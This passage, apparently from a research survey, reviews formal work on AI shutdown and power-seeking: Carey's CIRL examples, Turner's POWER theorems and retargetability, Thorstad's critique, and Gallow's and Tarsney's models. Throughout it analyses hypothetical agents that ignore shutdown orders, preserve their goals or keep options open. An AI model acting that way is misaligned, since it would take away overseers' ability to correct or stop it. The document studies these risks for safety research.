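Yudkowsky answered that an AI stops investigating when more evidence is no longer worth collecting, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects that, under any learning rule anyone can currently write down, its best estimate at that point will be far from what people value. If someone did find the right rule, the AI would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't let anyone switch it off or correct a mistake in the rule.

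The exchange ended without agreement. Its author thought the disagreement depended on whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence could correct. Yudkowsky's argument works if it could, and Russell's works otherwise. Russell's point about staying on assumes that the human's decision is good evidence by the AI's own standard, so it doesn't settle the matter. The paperclip AI knows that people will press the switch to stop it from making paperclips, but it has already ruled out the possibility that they are right.

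### When the robot's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that an ordinary programming error can have this effect. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the off-switch game.) In his example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, and only the human knows which. Nine robots in ten have the correct reward function, but the tenth has a sign error that makes it value the −50 outcome at +54.

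The faulty robot is uncertain about its objective, as it should be according to the theory. But it believes the risky action is worth either 2 or 54, both better than 1. Nothing the human tells it can change its choice, so it ignores an order to shut down. In 5% of games, the robot is faulty and the risky action is the harmful one. These games alone lower the average payoff by 2.5. Since no game can yield more than 2, the human expects to lose overall whatever orders they give.

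Hard-coding the robot to obey a shutdown order solves the problem at first. The human orders the safe action, then shuts the robot down if it takes the risky one, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can reach its goal by a route where the human can't order a shutdown, the faulty robot takes it. Carey then tries offering the robot a large reward for shutting down, but then the working robots shut down too. Offering exactly what the robot would otherwise have earned works if avoiding the shutdown button leaves the robot slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it leaves the robot even slightly better off.

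None of this contradicts the theorems of Hadfield-Menell or Milli and their colleagues, which assume that the robot reasons correctly from a correct model. Carey objects that an off switch is for cases where something has gone wrong, which can include the robot's model.

Milli and colleagues had already examined some errors of this kind. Their robot estimates how much the human cares about each feature of an action. When its model left out features that mattered to the human, the robot was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than one that always obeyed. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot was more obedient than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed. They therefore recommend including too many features rather than too few.

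They also propose a test of the robot's model. A robot with a good model should nearly always agree with the first order it receives, because it has no evidence yet that the order is wrong. So the robot obeys for a trial period and checks how often its model would have led it to follow a first order. If the model would not nearly always have done so, the robot keeps obeying. In simulations with a trial period of ten orders, this improved the results when the model was missing features and did no harm when none were missing.

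Carey replies with the example of a robot that records two different actions as the same action. The human always chooses the better one, and the robot predicts the human perfectly because it records either choice the same way, so it passes the test. When it starts acting for itself, it chooses the worse one every time. If the better action was shutting down, the robot will permanently ignore shutdown orders.

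These examples show that uncertainty protects people only against mistakes that the robot considers possible. They are small and Carey designed them to fail, so they don't show how often real systems would go wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify, works even when the rest of the system is faulty, and gives the robot no incentive to remove it. He thinks such a system could probably exist within the same framework.

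Some recent proposals also make shutdown depend less on what the robot can learn from it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) has the human's message say both what the human wants done and whether to shut down. Wanting a shutdown then counts as a preference in its own right, but the robot must still be trying to satisfy the human's preferences. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts the game of Garber and colleagues and gives the robot a small set of separate utilities, including a penalty tied to whether the off switch still works.

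## How fixed goals favour option-rich actions

An agent that has nothing left to learn can still have reason to keep its options open. Alexander Turner illustrates this with a small game in *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, his informal account of theorems he proved with colleagues. The player can eat candy or wait, and after waiting can eat chocolate or hug a friend. Whichever of these three the player picks continues forever.

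Suppose 300 players care mostly about the long run, and 100 of them like the candy ending best, 100 the chocolate and 100 the hug. The first group takes the candy at once. The other 200 wait, and for one step each of them has both the chocolate and the hug available. Then each player takes the ending they prefer and gives up the other for good.

None of the 200 players waited in order to find out what they wanted. If the hug were removed from the game, the chocolate lovers would still wait, because waiting is the only way to reach the chocolate. Two-thirds of the players kept two options open, although no player wanted more than one. The tendency to keep options open is a property of the whole population of goals, not a motive of any single player.

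The share of players who wait also depends on patience. A player who cares only about the next step compares eating candy with the experience of waiting, and is equally likely to prefer either. As the discount rate γ approaches 1, that share approaches two-thirds.

### Options as visit counts

Turner and colleagues develop this idea for Markov decision processes in general. Their agent knows its reward function and every transition probability, and it follows an optimal policy. In their main example, the agent starts at a fork, where it can shut down or enter the left or right room. Shutdown is terminal, and once inside, the agent can't leave either room. Past its doorway, the right room has two spots, R1 and R2, and the agent can stay at either or walk between them. The left room has L1, where the agent can stay, and L2, which it must leave after one step.

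To say what the agent's options are, Turner and colleagues count its visits to each state. If the agent follows a particular policy, the discounted number of visits to state *x* is:

f(*x*) = Σₜ γᵗ P(sₜ = *x*)

P(sₜ = *x*) is the probability that the agent is in state *x* after *t* steps. The policy's visit distribution lists the discounted visit count for each state. Multiplying each count by that state's reward and adding the results gives the policy's value. For example, if γ is 0.9 and the agent shuts down at once, it makes one visit to the fork and nine discounted visits to shutdown, so the policy's value is the fork's reward plus nine times the shutdown reward.

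The agent's options in a state are the different visit distributions it can produce from there. After shutdown it has only one, because every policy leads to the same result. At L1 it has two, since it can stay or alternate with L2. At R1 it has three, since it can stay, move to R2 and stay there, or alternate between them. Alternating between R1 and R2 doesn't matter for the theorems, because staying at whichever spot has the higher reward is always at least as good.

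An action's optimality probability is the chance that some optimal policy takes it when the reward function is drawn from a given distribution. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and only long-run reward counts. The right room is then best for about 47% of reward functions, the left room for 29% and shutdown for 24%.

### The POWER formula

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure it by how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If V*(s, γ) is the most discounted reward the agent can expect from state s under reward function R, the formula is:

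POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

E is the average over the distribution of reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't change. Multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ turns the total of later rewards into an average per step, so the measure doesn't grow without limit as γ approaches 1.

After shutdown, the agent collects the same reward R at every step. Its discounted later rewards add up to γR/(1 − γ), and multiplying by (1 − γ)/γ gives R. A random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/2, so the POWER of the shutdown state is 1/2. At R1, the agent does best by spending every later step at whichever of the two spots has the higher reward. The larger of two such random numbers averages 2/3, so the POWER of R1 is 2/3. With three lasting choices, it would be 3/4.

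L1's POWER falls in between, at (2/3 + γ/2)/(1 + γ), or about 0.59 when γ is 0.9, because an agent that prefers L2 can be there only every other step.

The formula finds the best policy for each reward function separately and then averages the results, so no agent has to compromise between goals. If R1 is worth 0.9 to an agent and R2 is worth 0.1, the agent stays at R1 and gets 0.9 per step, as it would if R2 didn't exist. R2 raises the average only because other agents would go there.

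### Swapping the rewards

Both measures depend on the distribution of reward functions. If the only possible reward function gives 1 for shutdown and 0 for everything else, no state has more POWER than shutdown, and shutting down is certain to be optimal. Early versions of the theorems excluded such cases by assuming rewards were independent and identically distributed across states. Later versions compare each reward function with rearrangements of itself.

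Suppose L1 is paired with R1, L2 with R2, and the left doorway with the right doorway, and that we swap the rewards within each pair for any reward function that favors the left room. The right room now has the left room's old rewards, and the agent can move around it at least as freely, so it can do at least as well there as it could on the left before the swap. The left room has the right room's old rewards and fewer ways to move around, so the agent can do no better there than it could on the right before the swap. Since the left room was better before the swap, the right room is better after it.

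Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so every reward function that favors the left room has its own partner that favors the right. But some reward functions that favor the right room still favor it after the swap. Suppose R2 is worth 10, L1 is worth 6 and everything else is worth 0. In the long run, the right room yields 10 per step and the left room 6. After the swap, L2 is worth 10 and R1 is worth 6, but the agent can spend only half its time at L2, so the left room yields 5 per step and the right room 6.

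Turner and colleagues define "most" reward functions by counting rearrangements of rewards. They take a reward function, list every way of reassigning its rewards among the states, and count how many of the resulting functions strictly favor each action. The action with more options must have a count at least as high as the other action's, whichever reward function they start from. Eight states with eight different rewards give 40,320 arrangements, and each counts equally, whether or not anyone would build an AI with that goal.

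"Most" also compares only two actions at a time. More reward functions favor the right room than the left, but when shutdown is included, the right room is best for 47% of them, which is less than a majority.

### The theorems and their conditions

Proposition 6.9 generalizes the comparison between the two rooms. It applies when the agent's options after one action include a copy of its options after another, meaning an exact match once some pairs of states have traded labels. At every discount rate, the action with more options then has two advantages:

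- It leads to at least as much POWER for most reward distributions, provided that the agent can't return to its current state after taking the other action.
- It is optimal at least as often for most reward distributions, provided that the agent can reach the states beyond these two actions only by taking one of them now, or an equivalent action.

The opposite claims are false if the action also offers something outside the copy that is uniquely best for some goal. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room that contains a vase would tend not to break it immediately, because doing so would remove options without adding any.

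Exact copies are rare, and Proposition 6.9 doesn't even cover the choice at the fork between shutdown and the right room. An agent that shuts down gets the shutdown reward from the next step onward, but an agent that goes right must first pass through a doorway where it can't stay, so the right room contains no exact copy of shutdown.

Theorem 6.13 avoids this by setting γ to 1, so that the agent maximizes its average reward and ignores anything temporary. Here, an outcome is the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state. If one set of outcomes contains a copy of another set, and neither shares any states with the remaining outcomes that could be uniquely best, then for most reward distributions the larger set is at least as likely as the smaller one to contain an optimal outcome.

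Corollary 6.14 applies this to a single state where the agent can stay forever. If there is another such state, then for most reward distributions, ending up somewhere other than the first is optimal at least as often as ending up in it. If there are three or more such states, the reverse claim is false.

The corollary is about where agents end up, so they can still pass through the state on the way. A robot may cross the center of a room even if it has no reason to stay there forever. But an agent can't pass through shutdown, so to end up elsewhere, it must never shut down. In Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player around a maze, being caught leads to a single "game over" state, while thousands of other outcomes require staying alive. Most reward functions therefore favor avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's usual score.

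Turner's informal account gives an example from tic-tac-toe, again with random rewards and a patient player. At one point, one move continues the game and leads to five more possible endings, while every other move ends the game. The continuing move has a 50% chance of being optimal, and each of the others has a 10% chance.

If the agent on the crowded server keeps backup_2023 today, it can still delete the folder later and then do anything it could have done after deleting it today. If only the long run counts, keeping the folder today loses nothing under any goal and gains something under goals that need the folder. If the agent discounts the future, a goal of freeing disk space can be better served by deleting at once. The agent is not waiting for information in either case.

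Agents in these models also don't keep collecting options. An agent that always chose the state with the most POWER might never settle on an ending, which is rarely the best way to achieve a goal. Turner compares gaining POWER to saving money, which people usually do so they can spend it. The paper also gives a counterexample in which the action that leads to more POWER is optimal for only a third of reward functions.

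### Agents that don't act optimally

An optimal policy can use options that no real agent would find. Turner and colleagues point out that there is a policy under which you buy the winning lottery ticket, but it would be odd to say you have the power to win the lottery.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which one state leads to two endings that are easy to reach, and another leads to three, two of which require finding one particular action among 10 to the power of 10¹⁰. The state with three endings has more POWER for most reward distributions. But an agent that can't find the two rare actions can reach only one ending from there, so it would have more control in the other state. They therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best policy the agent can find.

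Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, show that the swap argument holds even for agents that aren't optimal. It requires only a decision procedure with an adjustable setting, such as a reward function, that can redirect the procedure from one outcome to another.

Suppose an agent can bring about an outcome from set A or from a larger set B. Its decision procedure is retargetable from A to B if one fixed rearrangement turns every setting that makes A more likely than B into one that makes B more likely than A. Then, among all rearrangements of a given setting, at least as many favor B as favor A. If *n* different rearrangements each turn settings that favor A into settings that favor B, and no two ever produce the same setting, at least *n* times as many settings favor B as favor A.

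Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with a version of Pac-Man that has only three endings: the ghost, an apple and a cherry. The player picks the ending with the highest utility, and there are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0:

| Ghost | Apple | Cherry | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Ghost |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | Ghost |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Apple |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Apple |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Cherry |
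| 0 | 5 | 10 | Cherry |

The player survives under four assignments and dies under two. Swapping the ghost's utility with the apple's or the cherry's turns each fatal assignment into one where the player survives, so *n* is 2.

The result also covers procedures without anything like a goal. For example, one procedure takes a number from 1 to 6 and chooses the ghost only if the number is 1. This procedure is retargetable, and the agent survives for five of the six numbers. A procedure that chooses the ghost whatever the number isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

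The theorem's prediction depends on whether the setting redirects the choice of moves or of final outcomes. Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which a character explores a temple full of traps. Suppose the character has five possible moves and will die unless it climbs down a ladder. A procedure that scores the five moves and picks the highest will choose a fatal move for most sets of scores, while one that scores final outcomes will usually climb down, because nearly all the outcomes lie beyond the ladder. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first procedure to turning a steering wheel at random and the second to driving to a random destination.

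Changing the reward can redirect an agent toward distant outcomes only if its learning algorithm explores well enough to reach them. DQN, a learning algorithm from 2015, explores too poorly to leave the game's first room, so changing the reward can't make it leave. But if an algorithm that can explore the next three rooms has learned to stay in the first because keys are worth more than swords, swapping the two rewards will train it to leave and fetch a sword.

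From this, Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will generally be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power. Their argument is plausible for methods that people value for training agents to do many different tasks. But they reason from the game and don't measure how retargetability changes as training methods improve.

### Reward functions and trained goals

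Turner and colleagues presented the original theorems in 2021 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. Turner has since become doubtful about applying them to trained systems. In a note added to his informal account in May 2023, he called the account "correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

He objects that the account is unrealistic about what reward functions do. During training, the reward determines how the learning algorithm adjusts the agent's neural network. This doesn't guarantee that the network will try to maximize reward, especially in situations unlike those it was trained on. For example, a company that rewards an agent for freeing disk space might get an agent whose goal is an empty disk, or one that has only learned to run clean-up commands when a disk is full. A theorem about the optimal policy for that reward function might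 not describe either agent.

The argument from retargetability is less vulnerable to this objection because it requires only that different rewards produce agents that bring about different outcomes. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that a highly capable agent may develop its own goals during training, and that different rewards would give it different goals. If so, the swap argument could apply to those goals. They call this speculation, and only evidence from trained systems could establish it.

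### Does the argument reach human disempowerment?

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the mathematics but argues that it doesn't support fears of an AI catastrophe. His first objection, which he calls "premise shifting", is that the argument must show that many kinds of AI would pursue power far enough to disempower humanity permanently, but the theorems are about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown. Avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't stop an AI that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try.

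Thorstad also points out that POWER is just a good position from which to achieve one's goals, so an agent that wants to save the whales will seek it too. Thorstad says money would help him with many of his own goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. Disempowering people also might not keep an agent's options open. He cites Dmitri Gallow's point that it could leave the agent with fewer others to interact with.

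Turner and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They only conjecture that optimal agents will gather resources at others' expense, and they write that they don't yet formally understand when seeking POWER disempowers anyone. They also say their results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

However, resistance to shutdown would be a problem even if it didn't lead to catastrophe, since people need to be able to stop an agent that is making a mistake. The theorems are directly relevant to that problem. The bank example is consistent with them, because they allow for goals that rule out robbery, but it raises the question of how likely an AI is to have such a goal. Counting rearrangements can't answer that question.

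### The Dreamland problem

Thorstad next asks what would happen if designers replaced the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. An agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. By Proposition 6.9, most reward functions would then favor going to Dreamland.

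Designers can make the effect as large as they like by adding states where the agent can stay. Suppose an agent chooses between shutdown and a room with two spots where it can stay, with independent random rewards as before. In the long run, shutdown is best for one in three reward functions. If Dreamland, a set of 98 dream states, replaces the shutdown state, then Dreamland is best for 98 in 100.

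Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If the prediction is right, designers can easily remove the danger by telling their agents about Dreamland. If it is wrong, because a sophisticated agent would see little difference among the dream states, then counting states is a poor way to predict what agents will do. The agent's attitude to shutdown shouldn't depend on whether the model represents it as one state or 98.

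The best reply is to accept that the prediction is wrong and to count only differences that the agent's goal could be about. Turner and Tadepalli's framework allows this, because it can limit the count to a chosen set of reward functions. In one version of their Montezuma's Revenge example, the reward depends only on which items the character holds, so two screens that differ only in where the character is standing always have the same reward. If all 98 dream states must also have the same reward, Dreamland is best for one reward function in three, just as shutdown was.

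This preserves the argument for avoiding shutdown, but it also supports much of Thorstad's point. Although the agent could do the same things, the result fell from 98% to 33% when the assumption about which rewards could differ changed. Anyone who uses the theorems to predict an AI's behavior therefore has to say which differences in the world its goal might be about, and the theorems don't specify this. For an AI that does practical work, it seems reasonable to assume that most of those differences lie outside Dreamland, but that is an assumption about how people build and train such systems.

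### What permuted goals show about an actual agent

Thorstad's last objection is that rearranged goals are "motivationally inert". In the fork example, he imagines an agent that values shutdown at 3, both spots in the left room at 2, both spots in the right room at 1 and everything else at 0. This agent shuts down. Only 321 of the 1,680 distinct ways to assign the same rewards to the eight states make shutdown the single best choice in the long run. But the agent acts on the rewards it has, so the other 1,359 arrangements don't affect its decision.

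The count could still matter if the agent might easily have had different values, but Thorstad doubts this. He would help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, rather than rob her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, the share of rearrangements of his values that favor a crime would rise from half to three-quarters, but he would be no more likely to commit one. He argues that an intelligent AI with reasonably good training would likewise learn that shutting down is better than harming humanity.

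Turner and colleagues anticipated part of this objection. They note that some rearrangements may be more likely than others and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They offer their count as a starting point for someone who knows nothing about an agent's goal, and add that designers may still find it hard to specify a reward function that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

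Retargetability gives a fuller reply, because it connects at least some rearrangements to changes that people could make. An engineer can swap the reward for keys with the reward for swords, retrain the agent and see whether it leaves the room. If it does, the agent could have had the other goal. Nobody can do anything comparable to Thorstad's upbringing. But even a complete list of the goals that training could produce wouldn't show how often it produces each one.

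Thorstad's optimism about training also needs evidence. Earlier in the paper, he asks OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumors to cure cancer faster, and it refuses. That is some evidence that the model can recognize a bad way to pursue a goal, but weak evidence about what a much more capable agent would do unprompted. It also doesn't test whether the agent would accept shutdown.

Many goals that people would consider good also favor staying switched on. Turner and Tadepalli give the example of a robot mapmaker, whose owners would want it to avoid deactivation so that it could finish the map. A designer can't rely on good intentions toward people to make an agent indifferent to shutdown, because the agent can usually help them more while it is running.

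## Fixed goals in a world with chance

An agent can be certain of its goal and still not know what its actions will lead to. If it also expects to learn more before its last choice, it may keep its options open for both reasons. The philosophers Dmitri Gallow and Christian Tarsney have each used decision theory to study what an observer who knows nothing about such an agent's goal can predict about its choices.

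Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, separates two claims he finds in Bostrom's thesis. The first is that power or resources would help an agent reach its goal, and the second is that pursuing them would be rational. Thorstad draws the same distinction with his example of robbing a bank. Only the second claim predicts what an AI will do, so Gallow tests it.

### Goals drawn at random

Gallow represents an agent's desires by giving a number to every "world", a complete way history could go. The better a world satisfies the agent, the higher its number. The agent assigns probabilities to the worlds each act might bring about, and it chooses the act with the highest expected value. An observer who doesn't know the agent's numbers has a separate probability distribution over what they might be.

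Gallow calls the desires "sampled randomly" if the observer's distribution meets three conditions. The observer expects the same value for every world. Each world's value is as likely to be a given amount above that expected value as below it. The observer learns nothing about how much the agent likes some worlds by finding out how much it likes others.

Under these conditions, the agent is equally likely to prefer either of any two acts (Proposition 3). For any desires that favor act A over act B, we can reflect each world's value about the average, so that a world 3 points above the average moves to 3 points below it. The reflected desires favor B and are exactly as likely as the originals. If an agent faces a single choice between shutting down and staying on, the observer should therefore give even odds.

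### Acts that leave less to chance

With three or more acts, even odds between every pair don't make each act equally likely to be the best. Suppose that the observer's distribution for every world's value is the same bell curve. The spread of the agent's possible expected values for act A is then proportional to:

‖P_A‖ = √(Σ P_A(W)²)

P_A(W) is the probability the agent gives to world W if it does A. The formula yields 1 for an act with a certain outcome, about 0.71 for a coin toss between two worlds, and 0.1 for a hundred equally likely worlds. When an act could lead to many worlds, the ones the agent loves and the ones it hates tend to offset each other in the average. The value of an act with a certain outcome is more often extreme in either direction. Since the agent takes only the best act, the greater chance that such an act is terrible doesn't count against it.

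The agent is therefore more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance (Proposition 4). In Gallow's illustration, the agent takes the three available acts with probabilities of about 38%, 33% and 29%. In a simpler case, where two acts have certain outcomes and the third is a coin toss between two other worlds, the agent chooses each certain act about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30%.

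As the third act spreads its probability over more worlds, the probability that the agent chooses it falls toward 25%, but never below. Proposition 5 gives the general lower bound: with *n* acts to choose from, the agent takes any particular one with probability at least 1/2^(*n*−1), which is 25% for three acts and 12.5% for four. The bound holds because an act beats each other act half the time, and beating one makes it more likely to beat the rest.

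Propositions 4 and 5 apply to what Gallow calls "grand world" decisions, where the agent can care about which act it performs as well as what follows, so no two acts lead to the same world. If two acts could, an uncertain act might never be the single best choice, because the agent could always pick its favorite world directly.

The agent's bias toward predictable acts doesn't come from caution, and in a one-off decision the agent has no later choice that new information could improve. The bias doesn't make any particular act likely. Gallow notes that a person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but isn't at all likely to say either.

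### More choices later

Gallow describes a longer, multi-stage version of the choice in Turner's candy game. An agent can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and the game ends when it takes one. If there are ten prizes and each is equally likely to be the agent's favorite, the agent waits on the first day 90% of the time, again only to pursue its goal.

Gallow considers two theories of how a rational agent plans. A "resolute" agent picks the best complete plan at the start and sticks to it. A "sophisticated" agent predicts what it will want to do at each later stage and works backward from those predictions. Under both theories, he finds a bias toward acts that allow more choices later, although the size of the bias may differ.

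The same comparison favors keeping one's current desires. Suppose an agent can choose between *a* and *b* if it keeps its desires, but will certainly choose *a* if it changes them. Two of the three possible results require keeping its desires, so if their values are independent and drawn from the same distribution, it keeps them two-thirds of the time. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow claims only that in many decisions an agent is more likely to preserve them.

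The bias toward more choices can conflict with the bias toward leaving less to chance. Suppose one branch leads to a choice between two certain outcomes, and another leads to a choice among three. The second branch contains the agent's favorite 60% of the time. Now suppose each of the second branch's three outcomes is instead a lottery over a huge number of equally likely worlds. To almost any agent, all three lotteries are worth close to the average. The agent will therefore take the first branch whenever it likes either certain outcome better than average, which happens 75% of the time. This lowers the chance that it takes the branch with more choices from 60% to about 25%.

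Gallow suggests that an agent could leave more to chance in this way by improving its own intelligence, because it can't easily predict what it will choose once it is smarter. That would count against self-improvement, one of Bostrom's convergent goals.

Having more choices also doesn't always improve an agent's chance of survival. In another of Gallow's examples, an agent can take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with playing than with stopping, so an agent with random desires will probably play. Survival and further choices conflict here only because the safe option leaves the agent with nothing more to decide, whereas an AI that stays switched on can usually do many other things.

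### Objections to the random goals

Readers online criticized an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, in detail. One objected that none of Gallow's models included anything like acquiring technology, which puts an agent in a better position later. Gallow replied that his results cover every decision, and that any two complete plans are equally likely to be preferred. Plans that begin with acquiring power are more numerous but less predictable, and he had "no idea" which of the two resulting biases would be stronger in the reader's example.

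The commenter answered that comparing two complete plans was the wrong test. Suppose an agent can make a million small changes to the world, or spend its first step on technology that makes every later change ten times larger. The agent may be equally likely to prefer either of any two plans, yet nearly all the best plans could begin with the technology. The reply is sound because Proposition 3 compares one plan with another, while predicting the agent's first step requires adding up all the plans that begin the same way.

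Still, an agent might not favor the technology under Gallow's assumptions. In the commenter's example, the technology makes the effects of the available actions larger but doesn't add any actions. If the agent's values for all the resulting histories are independent and drawn from the same distribution, a large change is no more useful than a small one. The objection therefore depends on another that commenters raised, that worlds with shared features should have related values.

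The weakest of Gallow's assumptions is that the values of different worlds are independent, because few goals that anyone would give an AI make moving a grain of sand matter as much as destroying a city. Suppose an agent must choose among two small changes that lead to nearly identical worlds and two large changes that lead to very different ones. If the four worlds' values are independent, the agent's favorite is equally likely to come from a small or a large change. If nearly identical worlds must have nearly the same value, the two small changes amount to little more than one option, and a large change leads to the favorite about two-thirds of the time.

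Another commenter argued that the only non-arbitrary distribution over goals is the one that actual training produces. Gallow had told a different critic that he chose the most natural distribution he could find, to read Bostrom charitably, and had asked that critic what the right one would be. He ends the paper by calling for empirical work on which desires AI systems are likely to have.

One reader asked whether a bias toward predictability would lead an agent to eliminate other agents. Gallow answered that even if eliminating them made the world more predictable, the attempt itself might not be predictable, because it would depend on how people responded.

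### Options as sets of lotteries

Tarsney places only three conditions on his random agent's utilities: any assignment of utilities to outcomes is as likely as the same utilities rearranged, no range of assignments has zero probability, and the agent is almost certainly not indifferent among all outcomes. The utilities of different outcomes don't have to be independent.

He represents a decision as a tree, in which the agent chooses the branch at some points and chance determines the branch at others. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each of its own points. Combined with the probabilities at the chance points, it produces a lottery, which gives the probability of each final outcome. From any position in the tree, the agent can therefore bring about a certain set of lotteries. An expected-utility maximizer compares two positions by the best lottery each offers.

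A ranking of positions is a convergent instrumental goal if it predicts the choices of random agents, whichever distribution their utilities come from. Tarsney defines three strengths of convergence. It is weak if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked position, strict if the agent is more likely to choose it, and absolute if the agent chooses it with probability 1. He then tests four definitions of power:

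| One position gives more power than another if | Convergence |
|---|---|
| It offers all the other's lotteries and at least one more | Strict |
| All the other's lotteries lie in the interior of its own set | Absolute |
| The first condition holds after relabeling the outcomes | Weak |
| The second condition holds after relabeling the outcomes | Strict |

A lottery is in the interior of the set of lotteries available to an agent if the agent could shift a little probability from any outcome to any other. If the agent prefers some outcomes to others, it can then always find a slightly better lottery. More money or computing power might let an agent make this kind of improvement.

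Relabeling outcomes, as in Turner and colleagues' theorems, allows comparisons between positions that lead to different outcomes, but it can weaken the prediction. Suppose that going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down gives a choice between two lotteries over the same outcomes, (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). If outcomes 1 and 2 swap labels, the lottery from going up becomes the first of these, so going down gives more power by the third definition. But agents that prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 go up and agents with the opposite preference go down, so the odds of going up or down are even. The extra lottery is useful only to agents that would have gone down anyway.

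The first two definitions never apply in Gallow's grand worlds, where each outcome includes the act that led to it, so no two acts share a lottery. Tarsney acknowledges that an agent could dislike power-seeking itself, and then no goal would be absolutely convergent. He thinks weak and strict convergence could still hold, because an observer who knows nothing about the agent has no more reason to expect it to dislike power than to like it.

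### Why no ranking covers every option

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others, so it's possible that none of the four definitions applies. Tarsney proves that no ranking can compare every pair of positions and still be a convergent goal (his Proposition 5). His proof uses two positions that different kinds of agents would rank differently.

Suppose there are ten outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out a single outcome, and the other nine are then equally likely. In the other, it can raise one outcome's probability to 25%, leaving each of the rest at about 8.3%. The expected utilities depend on how easy the agent is to please:

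| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

Either kind of agent could single out any of the ten outcomes, so both are consistent with an observer having no reason to favor one outcome over another. A distribution can satisfy all of Tarsney's conditions and still be arbitrarily close to containing only one kind of agent, so whichever position we rank first, our prediction will be wrong for some of these distributions. Turner and colleagues' POWER gives every state a number, but only after someone has chosen a distribution of reward functions.

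An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it could gain absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position can be better for any agent. The hard-to-please agent would go from 0.25 to 1, so it would accept up to a 75% chance of ending with nothing for a chance at absolute power. The easy-to-please agent can already get 1 by ruling out the only outcome it dislikes, so it wouldn't take any risk.

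Absolute power is probably impossible in practice, but near-absolute power would be almost as attractive to most agents. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more informative about AI systems with a good chance of gaining such power than about systems in a world where many agents limit one another's power. Even then, an observer has to know what the agent could expect without seeking power and what it might lose by trying.

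His definition also doesn't require anyone else to lose power. If several friends order a pizza and each would accept whatever the others suggest, each of them has absolute power over the toppings.

### Splitting one agent's preference

Tarsney shows that free information never reduces the set of lotteries available to an agent, because the agent can ignore the information. Waiting to learn something can therefore count as gaining power, and so can keeping a resource the agent already knows it needs. If we know the agent's goal, we can distinguish these two cases with a small calculation.

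Suppose an agent has to move the folder backup_2023 to a new server tomorrow. The server will run one of two systems, with equal probability, and each system accepts a different file format. The agent can convert the folder to either format today, which destroys the original, or keep the original and convert it tomorrow, when it will know which system the server runs. Using the right format is worth 10 and using the wrong one is worth 0. The original also contains an index that makes the move faster, which is worth another 2, but only if the agent keeps the original until tomorrow.

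Converting today is worth 5 on average and keeping the folder is worth 12, so the agent prefers keeping it by 7. If someone tells the agent today which system the server will run, converting today is worth 10, because the agent can pick the right format. Keeping the folder is still worth 12, so the preference falls to 2. Of the original preference of 7, 5 was therefore uncertainty-driven and 2 was goal-driven.

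In general, let K and C be the values of keeping and converting when the event is hidden, and K′ and C′ their average values when the agent knows it in advance. Then:

K − C = [(C′ − C) − (K′ − K)] + (K′ − C′)

The part in square brackets is uncertainty-driven. It measures how much more the early news helps an agent that converts today than one that keeps the folder. The last part is the advantage of keeping the folder that remains after the news. Changing the example changes the split:

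| Case | Preference for keeping | Uncertainty-driven | Goal-driven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| The agent is 90% sure which system it will be | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| The agent won't learn the system before converting | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| There is no index, and waiting subtracts 1 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

In the third case, the agent is as uncertain as in the original example, but none of its preference for keeping the folder is uncertainty-driven. If it has to guess the format tomorrow anyway, keeping the folder is worth 7. Early news would raise the value of both choices by 5, so the difference between them would stay the same. In the last case, the agent keeps the folder only because it expects to learn something. If it knew the system today, it would convert the folder at once, while in the other three cases it would still keep it.

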